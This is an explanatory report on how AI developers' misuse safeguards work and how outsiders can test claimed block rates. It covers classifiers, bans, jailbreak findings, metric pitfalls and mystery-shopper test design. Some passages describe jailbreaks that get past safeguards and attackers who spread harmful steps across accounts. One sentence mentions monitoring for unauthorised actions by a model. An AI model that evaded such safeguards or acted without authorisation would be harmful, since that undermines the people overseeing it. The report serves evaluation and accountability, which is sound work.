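# Independently verifying AI developers' claims about blocking misuse

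## How AI developers enforce their usage policies, and who checks

A usage policy is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what people may not do with its models. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says the uses it may prohibit include threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity, the destruction of property and attempts to get around its safeguards. A violation is a request, conversation or whole account that breaches the policy, and a safeguard is any measure that refuses, blocks, detects or punishes violations.

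Developers also publish figures on how well their safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they catch. Most of these figures come from the company's own records and tests. In independent verification, people outside the company try to find out whether the figures are right, for instance by posing as ordinary customers and sending requests that break the rules, or by reading a random sample of conversations. Social media companies have published similar figures about the posts they remove, and outsiders have contradicted some of them.

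### One request, from prompt to ban

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks GPT-5.6 Sol for malware to release on strangers' computers. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026 (the others are Terra and Luna). OpenAI describes its safeguards in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model.

The first safeguard a user meets is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse requests that break its safety policies and perhaps offer something harmless instead. OpenAI tests these refusals on the model alone, without the other safeguards. On OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, Sol's answers scored 94.3% for safety, slightly below the earlier GPT-5.5's 95.8%.

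If the model starts to comply, the next safeguard is a classifier, a program (usually a trained model itself) that sorts material into categories such as harmless and suspect. For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which track the patterns of numbers inside the model while it writes. When a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending words to the user and runs a separate check on the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

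OpenAI also scans the messages in every conversation. A fast topical classifier picks out anything to do with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends it to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The safety reasoner compares the answer with a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high enough. On a test set of difficult cases, the combined system flagged 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material and 94.8% of the biological material.

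These safeguards cover only those subjects. Usage policies cover much more, and developers use different tools against misuse such as fraud and harassment campaigns, so a good score on biology is not evidence of how well a developer blocks fraud. Among these other tools, OpenAI mentions classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

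Our malware user may keep trying without success. Accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. Human reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, because an automated flag may miss what the user intended. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer study, or find a violation. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI may stop short of a ban and instead watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off the most sensitive capabilities, or prompt the user to apply for one of its programmes for vetted researchers.

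When OpenAI bans someone, it may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases stay between the company and the user, but OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It also publishes descriptions of selected bans. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports one of these bans, of a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement and to a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister.

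### A figure for every layer

Each layer has its own figure, and the figures can differ greatly. The best example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio evaluates AI models for biological risk, and OpenAI gave it several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before the model's release in November 2026. The versions used the same underlying model but had different safeguards turned on.

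One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The first version of the OpenAI model refused 2.1% of the requests with its biological classifiers off, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them without classifiers. SecureBio reported the drop, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% with the classifiers off. With the full production safeguards on, every version refused all the requests.

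The 2.1% probably makes the first version look worse than it was, because in some cases the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one before continuing to help, although SecureBio notes that this help could still apply to dangerous sequences. Even so, a tester with only the production version would have recorded 100% throughout and could not have known that the classifiers accounted for nearly all of that result. SecureBio cared about the difference because a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards) might bypass the classifiers, and because OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

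### The same model through different doors

OpenAI states that its enforcement thresholds and practices vary by surface, meaning the way a person reaches a model. Surfaces include ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the API, the interface other companies use to build the model into their own products.

Enforcement is particularly difficult on OpenAI's API because an account may belong to a business with thousands of users of its own. The business can attach a "safety identifier" to each user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without affecting the rest. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI has less information to distinguish an abusive user from the business's other customers.

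Safeguards also differ between accounts within the same product. ChatGPT applies tighter limits on sexual content and gore when OpenAI believes the user may be under 18. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI kept the safeguard layers of GPT-5.6 and added a stricter refusal setting for accounts it considers high-risk. An outside tester who sends many violating requests from one account could end up testing that stricter setting without knowing it.

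OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme loosens the cybersecurity safeguards for vetted defenders, who sometimes have to build a working demonstration of an attack to prove that a flaw is real. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved building such demonstrations under the default safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

The September card also describes a new monitor that covers ChatGPT, Codex and one of OpenAI's developer interfaces but not another, Chat Completions. The monitor targets unauthorised actions by the model, so this omission is not evidence of a gap in the misuse safeguards, but it does show that coverage can depend on a technical choice few customers would notice. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models released later that month, returned to the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 namesakes. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reviews the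 November card for the next generation, which again has separate sections for safety training and real-time safeguards.

In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released one new model in two configurations for different customers. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 either refuses a request that its classifiers flag or hands it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user so. A tester may therefore be grading an answer from a different model. The safeguards in the later Fable 5.1 have the same general aim but allow some searching for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked.

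A statement that "the model" blocks some share of harmful requests is incomplete until the company names the product or interface, the type of account and the safeguards that were switched on.

### What companies publish

Published enforcement figures come in four kinds. Counts of actions give the number of accounts the company banned or requests it blocked over some period. Recall on a test set is the share of known violations in the set that the safeguards caught, like the 80.6% for cybersecurity above. Estimated prevalence is the share of all use that violates the policy and gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would breach its harassment policy. Comparisons set a new model against an older one. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests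 in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

### Who the outsiders are, and what they can see

Journalists and campaign groups mostly read company publications, collect outputs that users have posted, and test the product through ordinary accounts. Academics do the same, but they often send more requests and state their method, and many use the API so that they can automate their tests. All these groups see the end result of the safeguards, but they often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it. They also seldom learn what happened to other users' accounts.

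Contracted evaluators see more. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private firms a test interface that mirrored the product. The firms could also read the safety reasoner's working and see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each request. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had comparable access plus the exact wording of the policies. In every round of testing, often within hours, it found "universal" jailbreaks for cybersecurity, meaning ones that work across many prohibited requests. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was shown, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

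That deep access produced a result that an ordinary customer would have had great trouble establishing, but it included no record of other customers' requests. An evaluator with a test version can learn how the safeguards respond to the evaluator's own requests, but not how many real violations the safeguards missed last month. Somebody has to look at internal logs to find that out. An auditor hired by the company may see them as far as the contract allows, and a regulator may see whatever the law lets it demand.

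OpenAI holds the logs, chooses the measure and benefits from a good result. It assembled the test set behind its scores of 80.6% and 94.8%, partly from its own traffic and partly from invented examples, and its employees helped validate it. The system card is a public summary of a longer internal safeguards report. OpenAI withholds the rest because some details could help attackers, which is a fair reason, but readers can't judge what the summary omits. The company also warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, test sets and graders (the people or models that decide what counts as a violation) change over time.

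The figures may still be accurate. OpenAI published the slight fall in biology refusals and the British institute's jailbreaks, both of which reflect badly on it. But readers have to rely on the company's willingness to publish unfavorable results.

### What companies promise about outside checks

A company could remove some of that reliance by committing in advance to let outsiders verify its safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such commitments. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. A safety framework, unlike a usage policy, sets out how a company means to manage catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

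One of the criteria used by Stelling and colleagues is whether third parties verify that safeguards against misuse are good enough. They call such verification "almost fully absent". OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored highest at 25%, which means partial treatment with little detail on the study's scale. Both leave outside verification to their own discretion. Anthropic scored 10% for promising to seek outside input while developing and conducting its assessments.

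The companies scored little better on related criteria. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on letting third parties repeat the stress tests of their safeguards; Anthropic reached 50% because it committed to sharing evaluation materials. All twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so even an outsider with full access would have had no promised number to check.

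These scores measure written promises, which may differ from practice. OpenAI's 25% seems low given the access it gave testers in the summer of 2026. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and that outsiders can't tell which without independent audits. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, one of the two top scorers on verification. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. Because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, the study doesn't show whether anyone checks enforcement against fraud or harassment, which is much of what a usage policy is for.

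Outside audits, broadly defined, were more common. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance with the framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a third-party review about once a year, but limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had completed its safeguards paperwork without sending the model a prohibited request.

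## What a claimed block rate measures

A block rate is the share of some set of violations that a developer's safeguards stopped, so it can't be interpreted until the developer names the set. "We block 95% of harmful requests" could refer to every harmful request that customers sent last month, or to a few hundred examples that the company's staff collected. An auditor who wanted to test the safeguards, and not only check the paperwork, would first need to know which set the company used.

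### One service, five measures

A hypothetical chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, of which 1,000 are violations. The company's automated system acts on 60 conversations, of which 50 are violations and 10 are not. Users report 2 more violations, and the company acts on those too. In total, the company acts on 62 conversations, catching 52 violations and missing 948.

Five measures describe this result:

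| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | violations acted on ÷ all violations | 52 ÷ 1,000 = 5.2% |
| Precision | violations acted on ÷ all actions | 52 ÷ 62 = 84% |
| False-positive rate | harmless conversations acted on ÷ all harmless conversations | 10 ÷ 999,000 = 0.001% |
| Prevalence | violations not stopped ÷ all conversations | 948 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.095% |
| Proactive rate | violations the company found before any report ÷ violations acted on | 50 ÷ 52 = 96% |

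The company failed to stop 948 of the 1,000 violations, but it could truthfully announce that it finds 96% of the violations it acts on before anyone reports them, that 84% of its actions are against real violations, and that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation it failed to stop.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure, because its denominator includes violations that nobody noticed. The company in the example has records of 62 actions but doesn't know that there were 1,000 violations. It could only estimate that number by having someone read conversations that the system took no action on.

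The proactive rate can improve while enforcement gets worse. If the company hides its report button and loses the two user reports, its proactive rate rises from 96% to 100% and its recall falls to 5%.

Prevalence depends on both how often people attempt violations and how often they succeed. The same 948 violations would have gotten through if users had attempted 18,960 and the safeguards had blocked 95% of them. A reader who sees only the prevalence can't tell an excellent system that is attacked often from a poor one that is rarely attacked.

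Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose the company installs a new system that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. On a test set of 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless conversations, it makes 950 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. On a live service with 1,000 violations in a million conversations, it makes 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, a precision below 9%. Recall should also be reported with a false-positive rate, since a system that blocks everything has a recall of 100%.

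### Facebook's 97%

In 2021 Facebook got into a public dispute over numbers much like those in the example. The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook employees estimated that the company removed a low-single-digit percentage of the posts that broke its hate-speech rules. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* republished the opening of the Journal's report.

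Other internal estimates weighted posts by how many people saw them. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the posts Facebook's automated systems removed accounted for 2% of all views of hate speech, and thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team estimated 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

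Facebook's public figure was a proactive rate of more than 97%, up from 23.6% when the company first reported it. The public and internal figures are compatible because Facebook found nearly all of the hate speech it removed before users reported it, but removed very little of the total. Fox Business also reports that around 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the technology look more successful in the public statistics than it was, as hiding the report button did in the example.

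Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, responded to the coverage in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that the right measure was prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05%. Rosen also objected to judging Facebook by removals alone. Facebook deleted posts automatically only when it was confident they were hate speech, because a lower threshold would also remove posts by people describing or condemning it. It showed doubtful posts to fewer people instead.

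Rosen has a good case for prevalence. A hateful post does more harm when more people see it, so counting views measures the harm better than counting posts. Prevalence also falls when Facebook shows a bad post to fewer people, which a removal count doesn't capture, and Facebook can't lower it by discouraging complaints.

Still, the leaked estimates concerned the share of violating material that Facebook removed, and Rosen offered no competing figure for that. Facebook could remove only 3% of hate speech and still report a prevalence of 0.05%, because hate speech makes up so little of what people view. Prevalence also depends on how much other content they view. If people watched more cooking videos and the same amount of hate speech, prevalence would fall even if moderation hadn't changed. Rosen credited improved AI with a significant portion of the drop, but a fall in prevalence can't show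 on its own whether Facebook caught more hate speech or people posted less. According to the documents, Facebook also didn't punish the accounts behind posts that it only demoted.

Facebook had also promised that the accounting firm EY would audit whether Facebook measured and reported its metrics accurately. Such an audit could confirm that Facebook calculated the 97% correctly and still leave the public no better informed about recall.

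Rosen's defence of prevalence does not apply well to AI misuse. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the harm depends on what that reader does with it. Five violations in 10,000 conversations might be tolerable if they are insults, but alarming if they are working instructions for a weapon. When misuse is rare and severe, prevalence will be close to zero whether or not the safeguards work, so recall is more useful.

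### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

On its Transparency Hub, a public website about its safety practices, Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals overturning the ban | Share of appeals that succeeded |
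|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

At least six explanations fit an almost eightfold rise in bans, and several may be true together:

- Claude had more users, who broke the rules about as often as before.
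- Users broke the rules more often, or organised groups opened large numbers of accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included scams, influence campaigns and illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers without permission.
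- Banned people came back more often, and Anthropic banned each new account.
- Anthropic got better at detecting violations.
- Anthropic began to ban people on weaker evidence.
- Anthropic enforced more of its rules. In August 2025 it gave breaches of the usage policy as the ground for a ban. By January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions. Someone banned for using Claude from an unsupported country may never have asked it for anything harmful. The wider wording already applied to the figures for late 2025, so it can't explain the jump by itself, but stricter enforcement of the regional rule could.

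The appeals help a little in choosing between these explanations. Users appealed about 3.6% of bans in late 2025 and 3.5% in early 2026. If nearly all the additional bans had hit throwaway accounts, that share should have fallen sharply, because owners of such accounts have little reason to appeal (unless the appeals were automated too). The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, which suggests Anthropic made more mistakes, though a more generous appeals process would have the same effect.

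The appeals don't measure Anthropic's precision either. The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of all bans, which is roughly a minimum for the share of mistakes. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. The true number may be lower, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, but some wrongly banned users will have switched to another chatbot instead.

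Recall, the share of violating accounts that Anthropic banned, is even harder to determine. Assuming every ban was correct, recall rose from 10% to 79% if 14.5 million accounts broke the rules in each half-year. If the number of violating accounts instead grew from 14.5 million to 114 million, recall stayed at 10% and far more violators escaped a ban. The published figures are consistent with both cases because a ban count includes only the violators Anthropic caught, and appeals come only from people it banned.

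Anthropic's child-safety figures have a similar problem. In the first half of 2025, it reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A year later, the half-year figure was 15,079. Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier for abuse images not yet in any database, which accounted for 2,018 of the later reports. The unit had also changed from pieces of content to reports, so a reader can't tell by what factor the count rose.

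### OpenAI's recall, forecast and "ten times"

OpenAI publishes recall for GPT-5.6's monitoring system, which scored 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI deliberately made the test set hard by including many borderline cases and some conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch. Recall may well be higher on cruder, more ordinary violations, but it may be lower on misuse that neither the investigators nor the people inventing examples had thought of.

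OpenAI also gives separate results for prompts and for the model's answers. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of the answers. The overall catch rate is higher than both, presumably because a case counts as caught when the monitor flags either one. If so, and if the two checks failed independently, together they would miss about 1.3% of the biology cases, but the monitor missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 5%, but the monitor missed 19.4%. The two checks seem to miss many of the same cases, so multiplying the miss rates of a system's layers is not a reliable way to estimate its strength.

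OpenAI forecast a prevalence of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and having software label the answers. The forecast counts the model's violating answers before any other safeguard is applied, so users should encounter a lower rate. It doesn't count harassing requests that the model refuses, so it can't be used to calculate recall, which requires the number of attempts.

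A prevalence sounds worse as a count of violations than as a percentage of compliant outputs. In the card for its earlier model GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI expected 99.9534% of outputs not to violate the harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI changed its forecasting method between the two models, so the figures don't show that harassment fell by four-fifths. Companies are also hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models. He would like them to test each other's.

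OpenAI's third claim is that the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. OpenAI does not give either count alongside this ratio. In the imaginary service above, a tenfold rise would increase the company's actions from 62 to 620. If the additional 558 were all violations, recall would rise from 5% to 61%. If they were all harmless conversations, recall would stay at 5% and precision would fall to 8%.

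If users' behaviour stayed the same and every block was correct, the ratio implies that the old safeguards caught at most a tenth of the harmful activity, since the new ones can't block more than all of it. Either the old safeguards were that weak, or harmful activity increased, or some of the new blocks stopped harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards can get in the way of benign users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

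### From "we block 95%" to "misuse is prevented"

Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its safeguards block 95% of the violations in its tests. To conclude that the safeguards prevent misuse, a reader has to make five assumptions, each open to objection: that the test set resembles real misuse, that the labels are right, that the developer tested the product people use, that attackers don't adapt, and that blocking a step stops the harm.

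A test set contains the misuse that its makers know about or can imagine, and changing the set can greatly change the score. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers scored 94.3% for safety on OpenAI's most severe biology prompts. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested Sol on other severe biology prompts, which attacking models had written to get past earlier GPT models, and Sol refused 10.3% of them. The production classifiers were off both times, so the difference comes almost entirely from the choice of prompts. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the second set, but it had some advantage because the prompts were designed to defeat older models. OpenAI correctly says that results on these adversarial prompts don't represent real traffic. Few users are as skilled or persistent as an attacking model, but those few may matter most.

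Even with a representative set, somebody has to decide which items are violations. In cybersecurity, the same request can come from a company's own security team or from an attacker. OpenAI permits people to look for vulnerabilities in code under human direction and prohibits chained attacks on other people's live systems, so the right label may depend on who owns the target, which a conversation often doesn't reveal. Labelling errors distort the results more when violations are rare. If OpenAI's automatic grader wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harassment, it would produce 10 false violations per 100,000 turns, more than the entire forecast of 8.6. Missed violations are harder to spot. When the grader and the safeguard are similar models, they may miss the same violations, which are then counted as harmless conversations that the safeguard correctly allowed.

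The company may also have tested a configuration that some of its users never use. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra went from 2.1% to 100% when the classifiers were switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap of this kind. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors use the models. About 50,000 contractors had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The risk was probably smaller than that number suggests, since the general public did not have this access. But even a perfectly accurate recall figure for Anthropic's public products would not have covered those exchanges.

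Real attackers try again after a refusal. If safeguards stopped each attempt with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, someone who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent and people can lose their accounts for repeated violations, so this calculation shows only that 95% should not be read as the chance of stopping a given attacker. OpenAI uses a stricter measure in one set of jailbreak tests. It gives the attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

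OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks shows how quickly a block rate can change. With the best jailbreak it found, the attacking software solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the software's success rate with that jailbreak fell to zero, but the UK's AI Security Institute kept finding others.

Finally, a company may block a step without preventing the harm. OpenAI thinks severe harm takes a long chain of steps, which gives safeguards many chances to interrupt it. It expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and if every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially. With a 95% block rate and one try at each step, an attacker would get through three steps in a row about once in 8,000 attempts at the sequence.

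This is a good argument where the steps are separate obstacles and the safeguards recognise each as harmful. A universal jailbreak removes many of the obstacles at once, which is why OpenAI concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that a user can combine individually permitted steps, across sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful whole. A block rate calculated request by request would leave those steps out, because none would count as a violation by itself. An attacker can also take a blocked step to another company's model, or do it without AI.

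### What a testable claim has to state

An outsider can check a claim about blocking only if the company specifies what would make the claim true. The company has to name the category of violation, because a single figure for all misuse can hide a poor result on fraud behind a good one on biology. It also has to name the population, meaning the full set of items over which the rate is calculated. The population could be all violations by adult users in a given country or the 500 prompts in a test set, but a result for the prompts may not hold for the users.

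A block rate can be calculated per message, conversation, account or person, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose one person makes the same prohibited request in 20 conversations and the safeguards stop 19 of them. The block rate is 95% per conversation but zero per person, because the only person who tried got the answer.

The company must also state the surface and the period, because developers alter their safeguards from month to month. Finally, it must provide a labelling standard detailed enough that two independent reviewers of the same conversation would usually agree on whether it is a violation and whether the safeguards stopped it. Without that detail, a company could count a conversation as stopped when the model refused at first and then helped three messages later.

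A claim that met all these conditions might read: "From January to March 2027, our safeguards stopped at least 90% of conversations in the consumer app in which an adult user asked for a phishing message aimed at a real organisation, according to two trained reviewers using our published labelling guide." An outsider who thought the guide too lenient could still test the number. If a random sample of such conversations contained 40 violations and the safeguards had stopped 25 of them, the claim would almost certainly be false.

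## Mystery-shopper tests: sending planted violations through the ordinary product

Outsiders seldom get a random sample of a developer's real conversations, but they can run a mystery-shopper test. They write their own violations, called planted violations, send them through the product as ordinary customers, and count how many the safeguards stop. Because the testers know how many violations they sent, they can calculate recall for that set.

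The UK's AI Security Institute proved that GPT-5.6's safeguards could fail when it found universal jailbreaks for the model. But a search for jailbreaks doesn't measure how often ordinary violations get through, because the tester keeps trying until something works. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that one reproduced harmful answer shows what a model is capable of, while a clean result is almost no evidence about its capabilities, however many prompts were tried. To measure how often safeguards fail, a tester has to count the blocked requests as well as the ones that get through.

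A mystery shopper tests the full product, including the classifiers, reviewers and bans that a customer would encounter. A benchmark run on the bare model leaves these out, and SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed how much difference that can make.

Outsiders learn more about why a safeguard failed when they arrange the test with the developer, but the developer then knows about the test and supplies the version being tested. Mystery shoppers test whatever version the company is serving to other users that day.

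### Tobacco, violent games and shell companies

In the United States, a 1992 law known as the Synar Amendment makes states check whether shops sell tobacco to people under the legal age, which is now 21. The Code of Federal Regulations' *State law regarding sale of tobacco products* (2012) requires random, unannounced inspections every year, in a sample that represents the state's shops. Inspectors may not pick shops because of past violations, since the inspections are meant to measure the overall violation rate as well as catch offenders. The target is for no more than 20% of shops to fail. *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program*, from the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health (SAMHSA), adds that a state's list must cover at least 80% of its tobacco outlets and inspectors must complete at least 90% of the sample. A state that does not comply can lose up to 10% of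 a federal grant.

In the California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025), testers aged 16 to 20 tried to buy tobacco or vaping products in 964 shops, and 14.2% of the shops sold to them. The testers also recorded whether the clerk checked their photo ID. Clerks who checked made the sale 1.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for those who didn't, so nearly all the illegal sales came from clerks who didn't check.

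The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has run similar surveys of films, music and video games. These are a closer parallel to an AI usage policy because the entertainment industry set the age ratings itself. In 2003 the agency sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to 899 theaters and stores in 39 states. They were able to buy games rated M, for ages 17 and up, in 69% of attempts, down from 85% in 2000. In the 2012 survey the figure was 13%.

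That later survey also shows why a tester shouldn't generalise from one category to another. The retailer Target refused all 37 attempts to buy M-rated games, but sold R-rated DVDs, which have the same age limit, to 51% of the teenagers. Even the result for games is uncertain, because a retailer that sold games in 8% of such attempts would still refuse 37 in a row about 5% of the time.

The most ambitious programme tested identity checks at firms that set up companies for customers. A shell company has no real business of its own, and a criminal can hide behind one if nobody has recorded who owns it. Standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, therefore require these firms to identify their customers. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's team posed as consultants and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms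 in 181 countries. They requested a confidential company and recorded which identity documents each firm demanded.

Most of the emails got no reply. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8.7% of all approaches, and 22% of those that got a reply, led to an offer with no identification required. A customer would have had to approach about 11 firms on average to get an untraceable company. The average was more than 25 in offshore financial centres but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the FATF's founders. When the researchers repeated the study in 2020–21, the share of all approaches that led to such an offer was 10%. The two pools of firms differed, but there was no visible improvement after a decade of new rules.

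Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the behaviour of firms in the first round with the FATF's assessments of their countries' laws. The assessments did not significantly predict what firms did for two of the three relevant rules, and explained less than 4% of the variation for the third. Findley and colleagues found that a broader index of each country's laws explained more, accounting for 17% of the variation between countries. Laws made some difference, but an inspector who only read them would have learned little about the firms, and an auditor who only reads an AI company's policies could be in the same position.

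### Designing a test of an AI product

Suppose a developer claims that its chat app blocks at least 95% of requests for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. The tester first turns this claim into a hypothesis that a count could disprove, such as "no more than 5% of our planted phishing requests will get a usable message within ten turns".

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response, means little until the researcher specifies the harmful goals, the criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. The same is true of a block rate. For example, one study may make a single attempt at each goal, while another makes many and counts the goal as achieved if any attempt works. The second study will usually report a higher attack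 success rate against the same product.

**Scenarios.** The tester lists every policy category that the claim covers, writes more scenarios than the test needs, and draws from them at random within each category. For phishing, one scenario might involve a fake delivery notice and another a fake message from an employer. Random drawing stops the tester from choosing the scenarios that seem most likely to embarrass the company. It can't make the list complete, because nobody has a list of all the ways to misuse a chatbot, whereas a state can list most of its tobacco shops. The shell-company researchers had a similar problem. No register of firms existed, so they relied heavily on web searches, which Allred and colleagues think favoured prominent firms that were more likely to follow the rules.

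**Personas.** Each request comes from an invented person with a job, a reason for asking and a way of writing. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used 30 profiles, each combining a mental-health vulnerability with an intent, and had software play them in conversations with nine chatbots. The shell-company team interviewed dozens of firms and attended trade conferences to learn how a typical customer sounded, then wrote 33 versions of its email. Testers should assign personas to scenarios at random. Otherwise, a student and an office manager might seem to get different results only because the student had easier scenarios.

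**Accounts and surfaces.** Testers send the requests through ordinary accounts on every surface the claim covers. The mental-health audit reached its chatbots through OpenRouter, a service for developers, so its results may not apply to the consumer apps. OpenAI has a stricter setting for high-risk accounts, so testers also need to spread the violations over many accounts and record the order of requests on each.

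Testers pair every violating request with a harmless twin, a request that is similar in subject, length and tone but breaks no rule. For example, they could pair a request for a fake bank message with a request for a bank's genuine fraud warning, sent from a matching account. If the app blocks 96 of 100 violations and 40 of the 100 twins, it has met its 95% claim by refusing many legitimate requests.

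Twins also help the tester interpret refusals. In the shell-company study, Findley and colleagues sent low-risk requests alongside ones that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Firms refused the risky customers about as often as the others, so the researchers concluded that few firms were turning customers away because of the risk. Without the low-risk requests, they could have mistaken the refusals for vigilance.

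**Grading.** Two graders read each conversation separately, without knowing which company or surface it came from or what the other decided. They follow a written guide that distinguishes full help, partial help, a harmless alternative, a refusal and an answer that a filter cut off. The guide also has to cover technical errors. The shell-company study had a similar problem with firms that never replied, because they might have been cautious or just neglectful. Allred and colleagues sent those firms a neutral message asking whether they were still in business and served international customers. Fewer than 5% answered, which suggests that most of the silence had little to do with the suspicious request.

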